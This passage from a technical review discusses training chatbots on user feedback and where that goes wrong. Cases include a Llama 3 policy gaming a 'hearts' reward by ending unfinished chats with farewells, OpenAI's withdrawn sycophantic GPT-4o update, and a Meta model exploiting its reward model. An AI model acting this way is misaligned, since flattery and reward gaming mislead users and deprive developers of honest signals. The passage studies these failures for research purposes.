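They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with three reward models, for hearts, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety models were trained on annotators' pairwise comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. This is scalar reward maximisation on newly generated replies, though the algorithm is neither PPO nor GRPO. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

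| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. At the baseline rate, a million replies received about 1,000 hearts, and the aggressive version received about 280 more per million. The gain for the moderate version is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. Han and colleagues calculated this interval as if prompts were independent, but one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

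Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by at most 2%.

### Saying goodbye too early

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation that had gone well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, even though a user might have been grateful for help several turns earlier.

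The policy began to close conversations that users had not finished. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a chat, and the moderate version answered that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version replied "bye" each time. Han and colleagues saw this repetition mostly when the user's message was unclear, and about 97% of the aggressive version's replies did not contain "bye".

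These farewells are fluent, since each would read naturally at the end of a conversation, but they are incoherent as replies to a user who has just said hello or asked for something.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. This may matter more than the word "bye", because such questions often keep a conversation going until the user has what they need.

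The farewells explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.72% would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

Unlike in most cases of reward hacking, the reward model correctly predicted that the new replies would earn more hearts. But hearts are an incomplete measure of a good reply, so predicting them more accurately would not have solved the problem.

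Pairwise comparisons would probably have revealed the fault, because both replies in a pair answer the same message. A farewell at the start of a chat would be compared with a normal greeting and would usually lose. With hearts, the reward model compares replies from different conversations, some of which were already ending.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single labelled replies instead of pairs. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model fitted to these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred replies than one fitted to the pairs. However, random selection made good and bad labels equally likely at every point in a conversation. In real use, hearts cluster at the end of conversations, so the experiment left out the pattern that had led the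 policy to say goodbye.

They propose rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. In the original training, each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a farewell could get a high heart score without being scored for helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had trouble with user feedback on a larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

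Replies that agree when they should question or correct the user can still be fluent and follow closely from what the user has just said, so ratings of fluency and coherence could both stay high.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to its longer account, its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

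Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI presents this as an early assessment. It does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or report a version trained without the new reward, so the case provides no evidence about whether DPO would have done better. Preference pairs built from the same ratings could also have taught a model to agree too much.

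OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Neither measured sycophancy directly. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively. The company's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had rewarded the same kind of feedback as the thumbs ratings, so those ratings were unlikely to reveal its flaws.

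OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In May, it described its work on emotional reliance as research that was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, includes tests for emotional reliance.

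OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, by scoring replies for sycophancy and making the score part of the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score in offline tests fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B figures are preliminary, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop.

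### How developers now train conversation

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that developers often use both pairwise preference training and scalar reward maximisation on the same model. The most detailed report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a small set of pairs to quickly fix safety and style problems, and finally reinforcement learning to make conversations more engaging.

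The main reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to trained annotators' comparisons. Such a model goes out of date quickly. One reward model picked the preferred reply in only 54.6% of comparisons from the next batch of live chats with annotators, where guessing would give 50%. A new reward model whose training data included that batch reached 66.9%.

Nie and colleagues also tried predicting user reactions, but decided not to maximise them directly. Thumbs-up, like hearts, tended to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Users also rarely rewarded a clarifying question and instead reacted to the final answer, so a model of their reactions scored wordy replies higher than clarifying questions. The researchers used the predictions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning.

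Other developers do pairwise training last. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, describes using online DPO after reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning models' conversation. The developers remove the written reasoning before passing the reply to the reward model, so only the part meant for the user affects the score.

*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a form of online DPO that keeps some information about how strong a preference is. A reward model compares two newly generated replies and estimates the probability that one is better, so a 55% preference changes the policy less than a confident one.

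Some chatbots are trained by reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. xAI used reasoning models to score the style, personality and helpfulness of Grok 4.1, then compared it with its predecessor on live traffic in November 2025. Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of the blind comparisons, according to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*. That figure reflects every change between the two models, so the contribution of the new rewards can't be determined from it.

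*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses both pairwise preferences and human ratings of nine conversational qualities, which the developers collect regularly. They use this data to calibrate two judges, one that supplies rewards during reinforcement learning and one for testing. They report steady improvement, but measured it on an in-house comparison.

### Comparing training methods on live traffic

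Nie and colleagues also ran a rare matched test with real users, training two models from the same starting point on the same data, one with online DPO and the other with GRPO. The GRPO model scored 1.52% higher on engagement breadth, the average share of periods in a week when a user engages with the product. They suggest that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the replies to a prompt.

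The result agrees with the small differences that Lanchantin and colleagues found between the two algorithms when both learned from fresh replies. But the paper gives no margin of error for the result and does not report engagement depth, which measures how much people use the product once they engage. It also does not compare the two models' fluency or coherence.

Fresh prompts made at least as much difference as the algorithm. In a separate A/B test, training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning alone in a matched nine-day trial with 19,118 customers. It found critical errors in 0.9% of reviewed support conversations with the final GRPO model and 3.1% with the supervised one.

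Seven of the eight Meta models released to the public increased engagement. The exception, version 12, left the breadth of engagement almost unchanged and lowered its depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. This limit is a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases and one clear failure.

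Even the successful releases are hard to interpret, because they changed the training data and rewards together, and some added new features. Letting characters generate images on request, for example, raised breadth by 1.7%. People may also spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them or takes several turns to answer, so engagement isn't the same as quality. Outside researchers cannot check which explanation is right because the conversations and reward models are private.

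Nie and colleagues found faults in live traffic that give more direct evidence about the text of replies. Some replies repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length. They reduced these loops by 57.8% with several changes, including penalising long replies and excluding the end-of-reply marker from the DPO and online DPO losses. They do not explain why excluding the marker should help. DPO may have been lowering the marker's probability whenever it appeared in a rejected reply, which would make the model less likely to stop.

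The model also overused stock phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Cleaning up the fine-tuning examples and the prompts for reinforcement learning reduced repetitive phrases by 60%. The prompts matter because they contain earlier turns of the conversation, whose style the model tends to copy. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, yet the policy's replies still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to copying from earlier turns, though the reward model may also have given higher scores to the cheerful wording that often comes with emojis.
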